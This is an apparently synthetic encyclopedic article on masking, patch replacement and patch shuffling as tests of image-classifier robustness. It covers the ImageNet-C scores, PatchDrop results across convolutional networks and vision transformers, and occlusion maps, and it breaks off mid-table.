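# Local patch corruptions in image robustness evaluation: masking, replacing and shuffling parts of an image

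## What a local patch corruption is and how it is scored

A local patch corruption changes or moves one or more bounded regions of an image and leaves the rest alone. These regions are usually patches, which are square blocks of pixels. Global corruptions such as noise, blur or fog affect the whole image. Researchers apply local corruptions to test images to learn how much an image classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories) depends on particular parts of an image, and how easily damage to those parts makes it fail.

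Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Masking overwrites part of the image with a constant colour, called the fill, such as a flat grey square over the dog's eye. It tests whether the classifier can still name the dog from what remains. Patch replacement might instead cover the eye with a square of lawn copied from the same photograph, so the classifier loses the eye and also sees misleading evidence in its place. The term also includes replacing the eye with a blurred copy of itself, or with an adversarial patch, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to cause an error. Patch shuffling cuts the photograph into tiles, for example nine, and rearranges them. Every piece of the dog is still present, so shuffling tests whether the classifier needs the pieces in their original positions.

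All of these edits also add sharp edges, or seams, at the borders of the square and of the tiles. A model may react to these seams as well as to the lost eye.

### The formula

Wu (2026), in *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors for Robust Object Detection*, writes a local edit as

$$x' = M \odot C(x) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the edited one. $M$ is a map with the height and width of the image, with ones inside the edited region and zeros outside it. $C$ is the corruption operator, which alters the whole image, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula therefore takes the altered image inside the region and the original outside it. The coverage is the fraction of ones in $M$. Wu set it to 25% and 50%, with blur, noise or the loss of a thermal camera's signal as $C$.

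Masking is the case where $C$ returns one colour everywhere. If that colour is zero, the first term vanishes and $x' = (1 - M) \odot x$. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) masks 30% of the patches in pictures of faces this way, but zero in that work is a dull grey rather than black. Vision software commonly rescales pixel values before the network receives them, subtracting each colour channel's average over a large set of images, so a zero written after that step is the average colour. Two papers can therefore both describe patches "set to zero" and have used different fills. *NAS-PO* (2026), on training vision-language models (models that take an image and a question and reply in words), instead fills patches with the mean colour of each individual image.

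For replacement, $C$ returns other content, such as a blurred copy of the image or a copy shifted sideways so that the lawn covers the eye. In an adversarial patch, the attacker chooses the pixels freely. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems Beyond Consistent Samples* (2025) writes this as $(J - P) \odot x + P \odot x''$, where $J$ is all ones, $P$ marks the patch and $x''$ contains the attacker's pixels. This is the same formula with different letters. In a global corruption, $M$ is one at every pixel, so $x' = C(x)$.

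Shuffling is best written as a permutation $\pi$ of the numbered grid cells, where cell $i$ of the new image holds what cell $\pi(i)$ of the old one held. It could also be written by setting $M$ to one everywhere and calling the rearrangement $C$, but that would group it with whole-image corruptions such as fog and hide what distinguishes it. Shuffling moves pixels without changing their values, so the colour histogram stays the same. The grid size is the number of cells along one side, which is three in the dog example. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, and a random order leaves one tile in its original place on average, whatever the grid size.

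Some papers give the patch size instead, so a smaller number means a harsher shuffle. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does this when testing whether a network can still recognise the source of a generated picture after its patches are shuffled. Accuracy fell from 99.43% with 32×32 patches to 92.49% with 8×8 patches. The researchers trained a new network on shuffled images at each setting, so these figures measure how much information the shuffled patches still carry, not robustness. A robustness test uses shuffled images to evaluate a network trained on intact ones.

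A 224×224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. One 16×16 patch has 256 pixels, or 0.51% of the image. Four such patches cover about 2%, and 49 cover 25%. A tiny mask has no standard size in the literature, but it covers at most a few percent. Coverage does not measure the importance of the covered content, since the same 0.51% of a photograph may be a piece of sky or the only visible eye.

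### How a patch enters the two main kinds of network

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model ranks the correct class highest. Random guessing would give about 0.1%.

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer below. A unit in such a network depends only on a bounded region of the image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter width $k_l$ and the step, or stride, $s_l$ of each layer:

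$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Three layers of width 3 and stride 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the field grows to 11 pixels. Deep networks have much larger fields. The documentation of Araujo and colleagues' software library, *receptive field*, lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature. That is more than twice the width of the usual input, so any patch can in principle affect every unit of the last convolutional layer.

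In practice, the pixels in a unit's receptive field influence it very unevenly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a Gaussian curve, because central pixels reach the unit along many more paths than outer pixels do. In their analysis, the effective region, where pixels have substantial influence, widens with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to that number. The proofs concern simplified networks, and the effective region grows during training, but a small mask should still most affect the units whose fields are centred near it.

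The vision transformer, described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into a fixed grid of patches. With 16×16 patches, an image of 224×224 pixels yields a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The model adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence and predicts the class from that token's final state.

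Between input and output the tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each such layer the model computes three vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of all the values,

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Distance plays no built-in part, so a token in one corner can draw on a token in the opposite corner in the very first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training. The model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

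The effect of a patch corruption therefore depends on how it aligns with the grid. A 16×16 mask that coincides with a grid cell changes one token and leaves the other 195 intact at the input. The same mask shifted eight pixels right and eight down changes four. A masked token keeps its place and its position embedding, and the sequence keeps its length, a property that *NAS-PO* treats as critical to its own test. If the tiles of a shuffle follow the grid, each token keeps its content but receives the position embedding of its new location.

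### ImageNet-C, the standard global test

Local tests borrow much of their method from a benchmark of global damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran the ImageNet validation images through 15 kinds of corruption:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
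- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set, together called ImageNet-C. Its makers told researchers not to train on it, because it was meant to measure performance on corruptions a model was not trained on. None of the 15 is a local edit. Spatter, one of four extra corruptions supplied for tuning, comes closest because it simulates drops of rain or mud on the lens.

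Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide them by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With $E_{s,c}^f$ as the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

If AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images wrong on average and a newer model gets 60% wrong, the newer model's corruption error for fog is 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption error over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. The relative mCE first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the decline in accuracy caused by the corruption.

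The two scores can rank models differently. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0, so it made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more from its clean level. Its advantage on corrupted images came almost entirely from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

ImageNet-C has since become a less informative test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blurred and compressed pictures are common in the web-scale collections used to train current models, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the damage. Scores on ImageNet-C had plateaued across the 58 vision models they tested, but scores on LAION-C, their set of six artificial distortions, still varied widely. Two of the six replace patches over a large part of the image. Stickers pastes pieces of other images over the picture, and Mosaic replaces every small tile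 with a picture of similar colour. Laboratories still report ImageNet-C results. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large self-supervised image model, claims the best result among the models compared.

### The scores and how they can disagree

The simplest score is accuracy on the edited images, but, like the mCE, it doesn't separate the model's original accuracy from the drop caused by the edit. Relative accuracy is accuracy on the edited images divided by accuracy on the originals. Wu calls the corresponding ratio for object detectors "retention".

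The fooling rate measures how often an edit turns a model's correct classification of an image into a wrong one. To compare two models, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, take the $P$ images that both classify correctly, apply the edit, and count the $Q$ images that a given model now gets wrong. That model's fooling rate is $Q/P$. Using the same images ensures that neither model is tested on a harder set, but it excludes every image that only one of them classified correctly. For a single model, $P$ is the number of images it classified correctly before the edit.

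The answer-flip rate is the share of all images on which the model's answer differs from its own earlier answer, regardless of whether either is correct, as in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026). Other papers use the term differently. *NAS-PO* counts a flip only when a correct answer becomes wrong, which makes its flip rate a fooling rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip probability" mainly for changes between successive frames of a gradually altered image. Flip rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

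Relative accuracy and fooling rate are close relatives. If $G$ is the number of images that the model got wrong before the edit and right after it, then for a single model

$$\text{relative accuracy} = 1 - \text{fooling rate} + \frac{G}{P}$$

Lucky repairs therefore make relative accuracy a little kinder than the fooling rate. An invented case with 1,000 photographs shows how far the scores can part:

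| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 900 | 700 |
| Right before, wrong after | 200 | 84 |
| Wrong before, right after | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong before, a different wrong answer after | 30 | 172 |
| Accuracy on edited images | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| Relative accuracy | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Fooling rate | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Answer-flip rate | 25.0% | 27.0% |

Model A has higher accuracy on the edited images. Model B does better on relative accuracy and fooling rate because it keeps a larger share of its original correct answers. A is ahead again on answer flips, because the edit also switches B from one wrong answer to another. Someone choosing between the two for use on damaged photographs would probably want A. The fooling rate is a better measure of what the edit itself does to a model, provided that the clean accuracies are reported with it.

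A small drop in accuracy is also not always a good sign, because a model that answered from the wording of the question alone would lose nothing under any mask. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) sets half of the patches to zero for two vision-language models, using the same random mask for both. The paper's proposed model loses 7.3 points of accuracy, and the comparison model, Qwen-VL, loses 2.3. The paper explicitly avoids calling this a robustness result. The proposed model may tolerate missing pixels less well, or it may rely more on the image. A separate test, in which the researchers swapped in the wrong image, pointed to stronger reliance.

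### Random positions and the worst position

Every score above also depends on where the edit goes. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate average-case robustness, the expected accuracy over corruptions as they might occur, from worst-case robustness, the accuracy under the most harmful change within a budget. For a patch of fixed size and content, one can likewise average over random positions or search for the position that harms the prediction most.

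The fooling rate can be much higher when the mask covers the worst cell than when it covers a random one. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs correctly, and in 300 of them exactly one of the 196 grid cells makes the answer wrong when masked. Masking a random cell in each photograph then fools the model on about 1.5 of them on average, a fooling rate of 0.15%. Masking the worst cell fools it on 300, or 30%. The random-cell rate applies to chance damage, such as dirt on a lens, while the worst-cell rate applies to an opponent who chooses where to put a sticker, or to a researcher who wants to know whether any single small region determines the answer.

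Placement can also follow a rule between these extremes. In their tests with noise, blur and similar corruptions, Gu and colleagues chose patches at random from the 196. *NAS-PO* masks the patches the model attends to most and, as a control, an equal number that it attends to least. Both remove the same area, so the difference between the two flip rates reflects the choice of region.

The number of model runs needed to find the true worst case depends on how many different edits are allowed. Testing one patch at every grid position takes 196 runs per image. If the patch may start at any pixel, there are 209 × 209 = 43,681 positions, and four patches on the grid can be placed in about 59.6 million combinations. Beyond the smallest cases, researchers search only part of the space, so the worst result they find is a lower bound on the harm. Researchers working on certification aim for a guarantee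 instead. *MRCert* (2026), for example, considers every patch region of an allowed shape and size, with every possible content inside it. This is a much stronger requirement than robustness to a grey square in its worst position. An early paper, *Evaluating Model Robustness to Patch Perturbations*, proposed adding patch tests to the standard robustness benchmarks, with both ordinary corruption of patches and adversarial patches.

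## Masking patches in growing numbers

To find out how much of an image a classifier needs, researchers mask a growing share of it and record the accuracy at each step. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues named this test PatchDrop in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). In their experiments, vision transformers kept working with most of the image masked, while a convolutional network of similar size failed completely. Later experiments suggest that much of this gap came from the particular networks Naseer and colleagues compared.

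### The PatchDrop procedure

The test, called PatchDrop, uses the transformers' own grid of $N = 196$ patches. It sets every pixel in $M$ chosen patches to zero and gives the edited image to a classifier with unchanged weights. The ratio $M/N$, called the information loss, is the coverage. With 100 patches masked, it is 51%. The name PatchDrop is a little misleading, because a transformer still receives all 196 tokens.

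The random variant removes randomly chosen patches. Naseer and colleagues ran it five times on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and averaged the accuracies.

The salient variant masks the main object first. To find the object, the researchers use DINO, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels and whose attention tends to settle on the foreground. They measure how much attention flows from each patch into DINO's class token in the last layer. If $a_i$ is the share that comes from patch $i$, the salient variant masks the smallest set of patches $S$ for which

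$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i \geq Q$$

where $Q$ is a chosen level such as 50%. The non-salient variant starts from the other end and masks the patches with the least attention. Both variants need only one run, since $Q$ fixes the mask for each image. They don't find the worst case for the classifier under test, because DINO, a different model, chooses the patches.

$Q$ also differs from the share of the image that is masked. Naseer and colleagues give the example of an image in which 10% of the pixels, or about 20 patches, hold half of the foreground information. The other half would then be spread over the remaining 90%. So "50% dropped" can mean a tenth of the image in the salient variant, half of it in the random variant and most of it in the non-salient variant.

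### The results of 2021

The clearest contrast was between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The two models are similar in size, with about 23 and 22 million parameters respectively. With half of the patches masked at random, DeiT-S classified about 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, no better than random guessing. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches masked, which left only about 20 visible.

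Naseer and colleagues checked whether ResNet-50 was an unusually weak baseline. RegNetY, a newer convolutional family, was somewhat more robust than ResNet-50 but still much less robust than DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT model. Swin, a transformer that averages all its tokens instead of using a class token, was also far more robust than ResNet-50. Given these results, it was reasonable to attribute the robustness to the transformer architecture.

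They attributed the result to what they called a dynamic receptive field, meaning that a transformer can shift its attention to whatever is still visible. To test this, they put the same mask on every validation image and averaged DeiT-B's attention maps. The early layers attended to the whole image, while the later ones concentrated on the unmasked parts. They also compared each network's final features before and after masking. At 50% masking, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. This second measurement adds little to the difference in accuracy, since a network whose features have changed greatly will usually give a different answer.

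An aligned mask probably also helps a transformer because it changes only the masked tokens, so the visible ones reach the first layer unchanged. In a convolutional network, any filter that straddles the border of a mask mixes black pixels with the picture, usually from the first layer on.

An appendix experiment casts doubt on missing content as the explanation for ResNet-50's collapse. The researchers shrank each image to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 canvas. The black area made up about 67% of the canvas but covered no part of the picture. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% over the four corners and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The lower resolution may have contributed, but large black areas seem to have impaired this ResNet-50's performance even when the whole object was in view.

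### Newer networks and the same test

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a wider range of networks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design and training choices from transformers. Swin computes attention inside small windows, and VMamba reads the patches in sequence along four directions while updating an internal state. The table gives percent accuracy for masks of four widths, with half of the image masked at random. It shows the "base" size of every network except ResNet-50.

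| Network | Unmasked | 16-pixel masks | 8-pixel masks | 4-pixel masks | 1-pixel masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8 | 88.8 | 58.1 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| ViT-B | 97.5 | 89.2 | 40.0 | 15.2 | 43.3 |
| VMamba-B | 98.0 | 90.9 | 58.3 | 11.6 | 42.1 |
| Swin-B | 97.6 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 31.1 |

The 50% level is an inference. Malik and colleagues print ten rows of results, but the label runs from 10% to 90%, which would be nine levels. The first row is nearly the same for every mask size, so it must be the accuracy on unmasked images, which makes the sixth row the 50% level.

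With 16-pixel masks, ConvNeXt-B scored almost the same as ViT-B, and both were more than 86 points above ResNet-50, so the difference between convolution and attention does not by itself explain the early gap. At 90% masking, ConvNeXt-B scored 33.7%, ahead of ViT-B at 19.7% but behind Swin-B at 53.5%. Model size also mattered, though not consistently. The smallest ConvNeXt scored 70.1% at half coverage, almost 19 points below the largest, while the smallest VMamba (86.5%) beat the middle one (78.4%).

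These accuracies are high because the test images were easy. Malik and colleagues used 5,000 images from the validation set, and most of the networks scored 97% or 98% on them before masking. The same networks score between about 81% and 84% on the full set. The absolute figures therefore aren't comparable with those of Naseer and colleagues, but relative accuracy allows a rough comparison. At half coverage, ViT-B kept 91.5% of its unmasked accuracy, while DeiT-B kept 92.4% in Naseer and colleagues' 2021 study, falling from 81.7% to 75.5%.

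Tao, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)*, blackened random patches in the full ImageNet validation set. With 128 of the 196 patches masked, their ResNet-50 still scored 65.8%, and a ViT-B/16, the base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, scored 61.8%. In 2021, a ResNet-50 had dropped to chance with fewer patches masked.

The most likely explanation is a difference in training. Tao and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 80.85%, while the older standard weights for the same architecture reach about 76%, so theirs probably came from a newer training recipe. Newer recipes often include heavy augmentation of the kind DeiT used from the start. The fill colour could also differ, since both papers set pixels to zero, which may mean either black or the average colour.

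There is still some evidence that attention helped. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models without augmentation on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the natural textures of ImageNet images with artistic styles, and compared them with a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. The DeiT models again withstood masking better. So architecture may have made a difference under the older kind of training, and better training seems to have removed most of that difference. Nobody in these studies trained all the networks with the same recipe, so the effects of architecture and training can't be properly separated.

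Tao and colleagues see the retained accuracy as a problem. They argue that a classifier that confidently names a dog breed in a picture full of black squares has failed to detect that the picture is unnatural. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A wildlife camera with a dirty lens should still name the animal, but a system that screens images for tampering should react to the squares.

### Masking the object first

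Malik and colleagues also ran the salient variant, again using DINO to choose 16×16 patches. With half of the salient information removed, ConvNeXt-B scored 92.6%, ViT-B 85.3% and Swin-B 93.0%. ResNet-50 scored 44.8%, far more than its 2.4% with half of the patches masked at random. With 90% of the salient information removed, ConvNeXt-B scored 46.5%, ViT-B 24.7%, Swin-B 51.8% and ResNet-50 2.1%.

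Half of the salient information usually fits into a small part of the image, so the salient masks at this level probably covered much less of the image than the random ones. ResNet-50 did better under salient masking for this reason, not because it could do without the object. ViT-B did slightly worse under salient masking than under random masking (85.3% against 89.2%), even though less of the image was probably missing. The content of the masked patches seems to have mattered more than their number for ViT-B, while their number apparently mattered more for ResNet-50.

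DeiT-B gave a similar result in the 2021 study. It scored 68.1% and 71.3% when half of the total saliency was removed, starting from either the most or the least salient patches, and 75.5% when half the patches were masked at random. The caption contradicts itself about which of the first two scores belongs to the foreground. The two are close, although one mask hides the most prominent parts of the object and the other hides nearly everything else. A fairer test of importance would mask equal numbers of patches in both cases, as *NAS-PO* does.

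### Mask size and the token grid

At equal coverage, smaller masks can do much more harm than larger ones. The mask sizes in Malik and colleagues' tables are in pixels, not grid cells. Their appendix goes down to 1×1, which would mean a single mask over the whole image if the sizes described a grid.

A transformer with 16×16 patches suffers from small masks for a simple arithmetical reason. When aligned 16-pixel masks cover half of the image, 98 of the 196 tokens remain intact. An 8-pixel mask covers a quarter of a token, so a token escapes only if all four of its quarters do. With half of the quarters masked at random, the chance of that is about

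$$0.5^4 = 6.25\%$$

which leaves some 12 intact tokens per image. About 12 more are completely black, and the remaining 170 or so mix picture and fill.

The accuracies partly match this arithmetic. ViT-B fell from 89.2% with 16-pixel masks to 40.0% with 8-pixel masks. Swin-B lost only about 5 points, since Swin starts from patches of 4×4 pixels and an 8-pixel mask still covers whole tokens. With single-pixel masks, which damage Swin's tokens as well, Swin-B dropped to 31.1%, below ViT-B.

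But the number of intact tokens doesn't fully explain the results. ConvNeXt also begins by cutting the image into blocks of 4×4 pixels, yet ConvNeXt-B fell to 58.1% with 8-pixel masks. And single-pixel masks at half coverage leave almost no token of ViT-B intact, but the model scored 43.3%, slightly more than with 8-pixel masks and nearly three times as much as with 4-pixel masks. Perhaps most masked pixels then have visible neighbours on several sides, so outlines survive in a darker, grainy picture. At that scale, the masking resembles noise over the whole image more than an object blocking the view.

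Malik and colleagues also removed pixels within each patch, increasing the share removed along the direction in which VMamba scans the image. ViT models did poorly, while ConvNeXt and VMamba did well. One possible explanation is that many tokens were partly damaged. In this test, however, all the networks did better with smaller patches, because the loss of information became more gradual. The rule that smaller patches do more harm therefore holds for randomly chosen patches at fixed coverage, and only down to a width of a few pixels.

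Naseer and colleagues had already tested whether their aligned masks favoured transformers. When they varied the grid, transformers did much better if the mask width was a multiple of their patch width, as with a 7×7 grid of 32-pixel masks. With a 4×4 grid of 56-pixel masks, their lead over convolutional networks shrank considerably at high coverage, probably because such large masks hide the whole object from any model. The researchers then shifted the 16-pixel masks slightly so that none lined up with a token. The transformers stayed ahead of ResNet-50, although ViT-L, the largest, lost a lot of accuracy. Masking single pixels produced the same ranking, with lower accuracy overall.

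They concluded that alignment strengthened the trend but did not create it. That was fair for their comparison, in which ResNet-50 was so weak that a transformer could lose many points to misalignment and still score higher. The effect of misalignment is visible in the comparison by Tao and colleagues, who used a stronger ResNet-50. The next table gives their accuracies in percent, along with the share of intact tokens, which follows from the geometry of the two grids.

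| Coverage | Mask width | Tokens left intact | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 pixels | about 29% | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 14 pixels | about 6% | 46.1 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 7 pixels | under 0.2% | 22.8 | 28.6 |
| 65% | 32 pixels | 35% | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| 65% | 16 pixels | 35% | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| 65% | 8 pixels | about 1.4% | 16.2 | 28.5 |
| 77% | 28 pixels | about 10% | 43.4 | 59.6 |
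| 77% | 14 pixels | about 0.3% | 9.1 | 54.6 |

The effect of the token grid is clearest when the patch size drops from 28 to 14 pixels. At half coverage, ResNet-50 lost about 2 points from this change and ViT-B/16 lost about 21. At 77% coverage, the losses were 5 and 34 points. Most of the difference probably comes from damaged tokens, since ResNet-50 has no 16-pixel grid with which patches must align. Reducing the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels, both of which fit the grid, changed almost nothing for ViT-B/16.

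The step from 16 to 8 pixels is another matter, because ResNet-50 lost 37 points there and ViT-B/16 lost 46. Small masks must therefore do some harm that has nothing to do with tokens. They break up features such as an eye or an ear all over the image, and they create more seams. With half of an $n \times n$ grid masked at random, about half of all neighbouring pairs of cells consist of one masked and one visible cell, so the total length of the seams in a 224-pixel image is about

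$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2n(n-1) \cdot \frac{224}{n} = 224(n-1)$$

pixels. That is 2,912 pixels for 16-pixel masks ($n = 14$) and 6,048 for 8-pixel masks ($n = 28$), with the same amount of picture hidden in both cases.

A masking result therefore means little without the mask width and each model's patch width. At 65% coverage, ViT-B/16 keeps three quarters of its clean accuracy when the masks are 16 pixels wide, but only one fifth when they are 8 pixels wide. Testing only with 16-pixel masks also favors models with 16-pixel patches over models with 14-pixel patches, a common size among recent image models.

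### Models that learn from masked images

Many newer image models are trained on incomplete images, which should prepare them for this test. A masked autoencoder (MAE), for example, learns by reconstructing hidden patches. *Growing to See* (2026) tests large vision transformers after 50,000 steps of this training. With half of the input masked at random, the ordinary MAE model kept about 52% of its clean accuracy. A variant trained with stacking, which adds layers in stages during training, kept about 75%.

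The 52% figure is surprisingly low for a network trained almost entirely on masked images. One possible reason is that the standard MAE removes hidden patches from the encoder's input, so the encoder never receives painted-over patches. The short training may also contribute. The 23-point gap between two versions of the same network is further evidence that training can matter as much as architecture. But with the DINOv3 training recipe, the grown and ordinary versions of the same kind of network lost accuracy at nearly the same rate.

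*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares training with and without masks more directly. Its baseline is CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. The researchers trained one CLIP model on whole images and another on images that were increasingly masked as training went on. They also trained their own model, DREAM, with masks, and it learns to generate images as well. Once the masks covered more than 20% of the test image, both mask-trained models beat ordinary CLIP, but only by roughly 0.7%. Above 80% coverage, DREAM had more than 6.2 times CLIP's accuracy. A ratio that large can come from a difference of a few percentage points when the lower score is close to zero, so it is weaker evidence of practical robustness than it sounds.

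*CODI* (2026) tests a self-supervised vision transformer with both random masking and masking of the most attended patches. It evaluates the features with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test image the label of the training images with the most similar features. This avoids training a new classifier, which could compensate for the damage. The model's lead over the comparison models grew at high rates of random masking. It also kept a clear lead when the most attended patches were missing, which suggests that it relies less on a few prominent parts of the object.

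Black squares only approximate the objects that block the view in real photographs. *PoseBench* (2026) uses natural occlusion, in a task where a model must retrieve images that show an object in the same pose. The researchers grouped the photographs by how much of the object's surface was visible. As visibility dropped from full to less than a quarter, scores fell least for DINOv2 models, the predecessors of DINOv3. They fell most for ordinary supervised vision transformers and BEiT, although BEiT too learns by predicting masked patches. The score of DeiT III, a later relative of the networks in the 2021 study, barely changed, but it was low at every level of visibility (between 0.53 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect). The researchers call this a floor effect and don't count it as robustness.

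## Tiny masks and small visible regions

A classifier that still works when half the image is randomly masked may depend on one small part of it, because random masks often leave that part visible. Researchers test for this in two ways. They move a tiny mask over the image and record the true class's score at each position, or they hide everything except a small region and check whether the model still classifies the image correctly. The results can seem to conflict, since the score may barely drop under any single tiny mask even when the network can classify the image from a twentieth of its pixels.

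### The sliding-mask test

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a convolutional network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct class, and repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole image. This gave a map of the probabilities by square position.

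*Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based way of locating a network's evidence, records the change in score instead:

$$D(u) = f_c(x) - f_c(x'_u)$$

Here $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $x'_u$ is the image with the mask at position $u$. A large positive value means the mask hid evidence for the class. A negative value means the score rose, perhaps because the mask hid evidence for a competing class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, covering the dog can raise the score for the cat.

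One of Zeiler and Fergus's three examples is a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. That counts as an error, though "tennis ball" is a reasonable label for the visible part of the image. In a picture of a car, the lettering produced the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer, but the final answer depended most on the wheel. So a strong internal response to a region doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it.

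The map also depends on the size of the mask. *Grad-CAM* tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. On a 224-pixel image, a 35-pixel square covers 2.4% of the area and a 90-pixel square 16%. A mask that is too small leaves part of an eye or a wheel showing, while a large one hides several features at once. The step between positions determines how many times the model must run. Moving a 35-pixel mask 7 pixels at a time takes 28 × 28 = 784 runs per image.

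The fill also matters. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant in which Zhou and colleagues filled the square with random pixels instead of grey. If two fills give different maps, part of the response must come from the fill.

### Peaks and flat maps

A single sharp peak suggests that the model relies heavily on one piece of local evidence. A flat map suggests that the model can do without any one region of that size, but it may still use local evidence.

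Suppose a network recognises a dog whenever at least one eye is visible, and uses nothing else. A mask over one eye leaves the other visible, so the map is flat even over the only two features the network uses. Masking both eyes would reveal the dependence, but testing pairs takes much more computation, since 36 positions already give 630 pairs.

Probabilities can flatten a map as well. For two classes, the network's probability for the true one is

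$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin between the two raw scores. If $m$ is 10 and a mask removes 4 of it, the probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. With a starting margin of 4, the same loss takes the probability from 98.2% to 50%. Two photographs can therefore give very different maps although the masked feature contributed equally to both. Plotting the margin avoids this problem, but it does nothing about redundant cues.

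### The worst of 36 positions

The gap between the worst-case and average fooling rates depends on how much the failures at different positions overlap. Suppose the positions form a 6×6 grid, so that each mask covers 2.8% of the image, and a mask at each position causes errors on 3% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The average fooling rate is then 3%.

If $A_u$ is the set of images that fail at position $u$, the share of images with at least one failing position lies between two limits:

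$$\max_u P(A_u) \;\leq\; P\Big(\bigcup_u A_u\Big) \;\leq\; \min\Big(1, \sum_u P(A_u)\Big)$$

The lower limit is 3%, which applies if the same images fail at every position. The sum on the right is 108%, so the upper limit is 100%. If failures at different positions are independent, the share is

$$1 - 0.97^{36} \approx 67\%$$

The average image has 36 × 0.03 = 1.08 failing positions in all three cases, but the failures are distributed differently across images. If every vulnerable image fails at four positions, for example because neighbouring masks touch the same feature, the share of vulnerable images is 1.08/4 = 27%. Real failures probably cluster, since some images are harder than others, but the amount of clustering can't be calculated from the average alone, so an evaluation has to keep the result for every image at every position. The same applies when the moving square is an adversarial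 patch.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured both the random and the worst case for a different small edit. They resized each image to 256×256 pixels, cut out a 224×224 crop and then moved the crop slightly. Moving it one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column of pixels and adds a new one on the right, as if the camera had turned a little. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images whose predicted label changed. Open-CLIP is an openly released version of CLIP.

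| Network | Random shift, size 1 | Worst shift, size 1 | Random shift, size 9 | Worst shift, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
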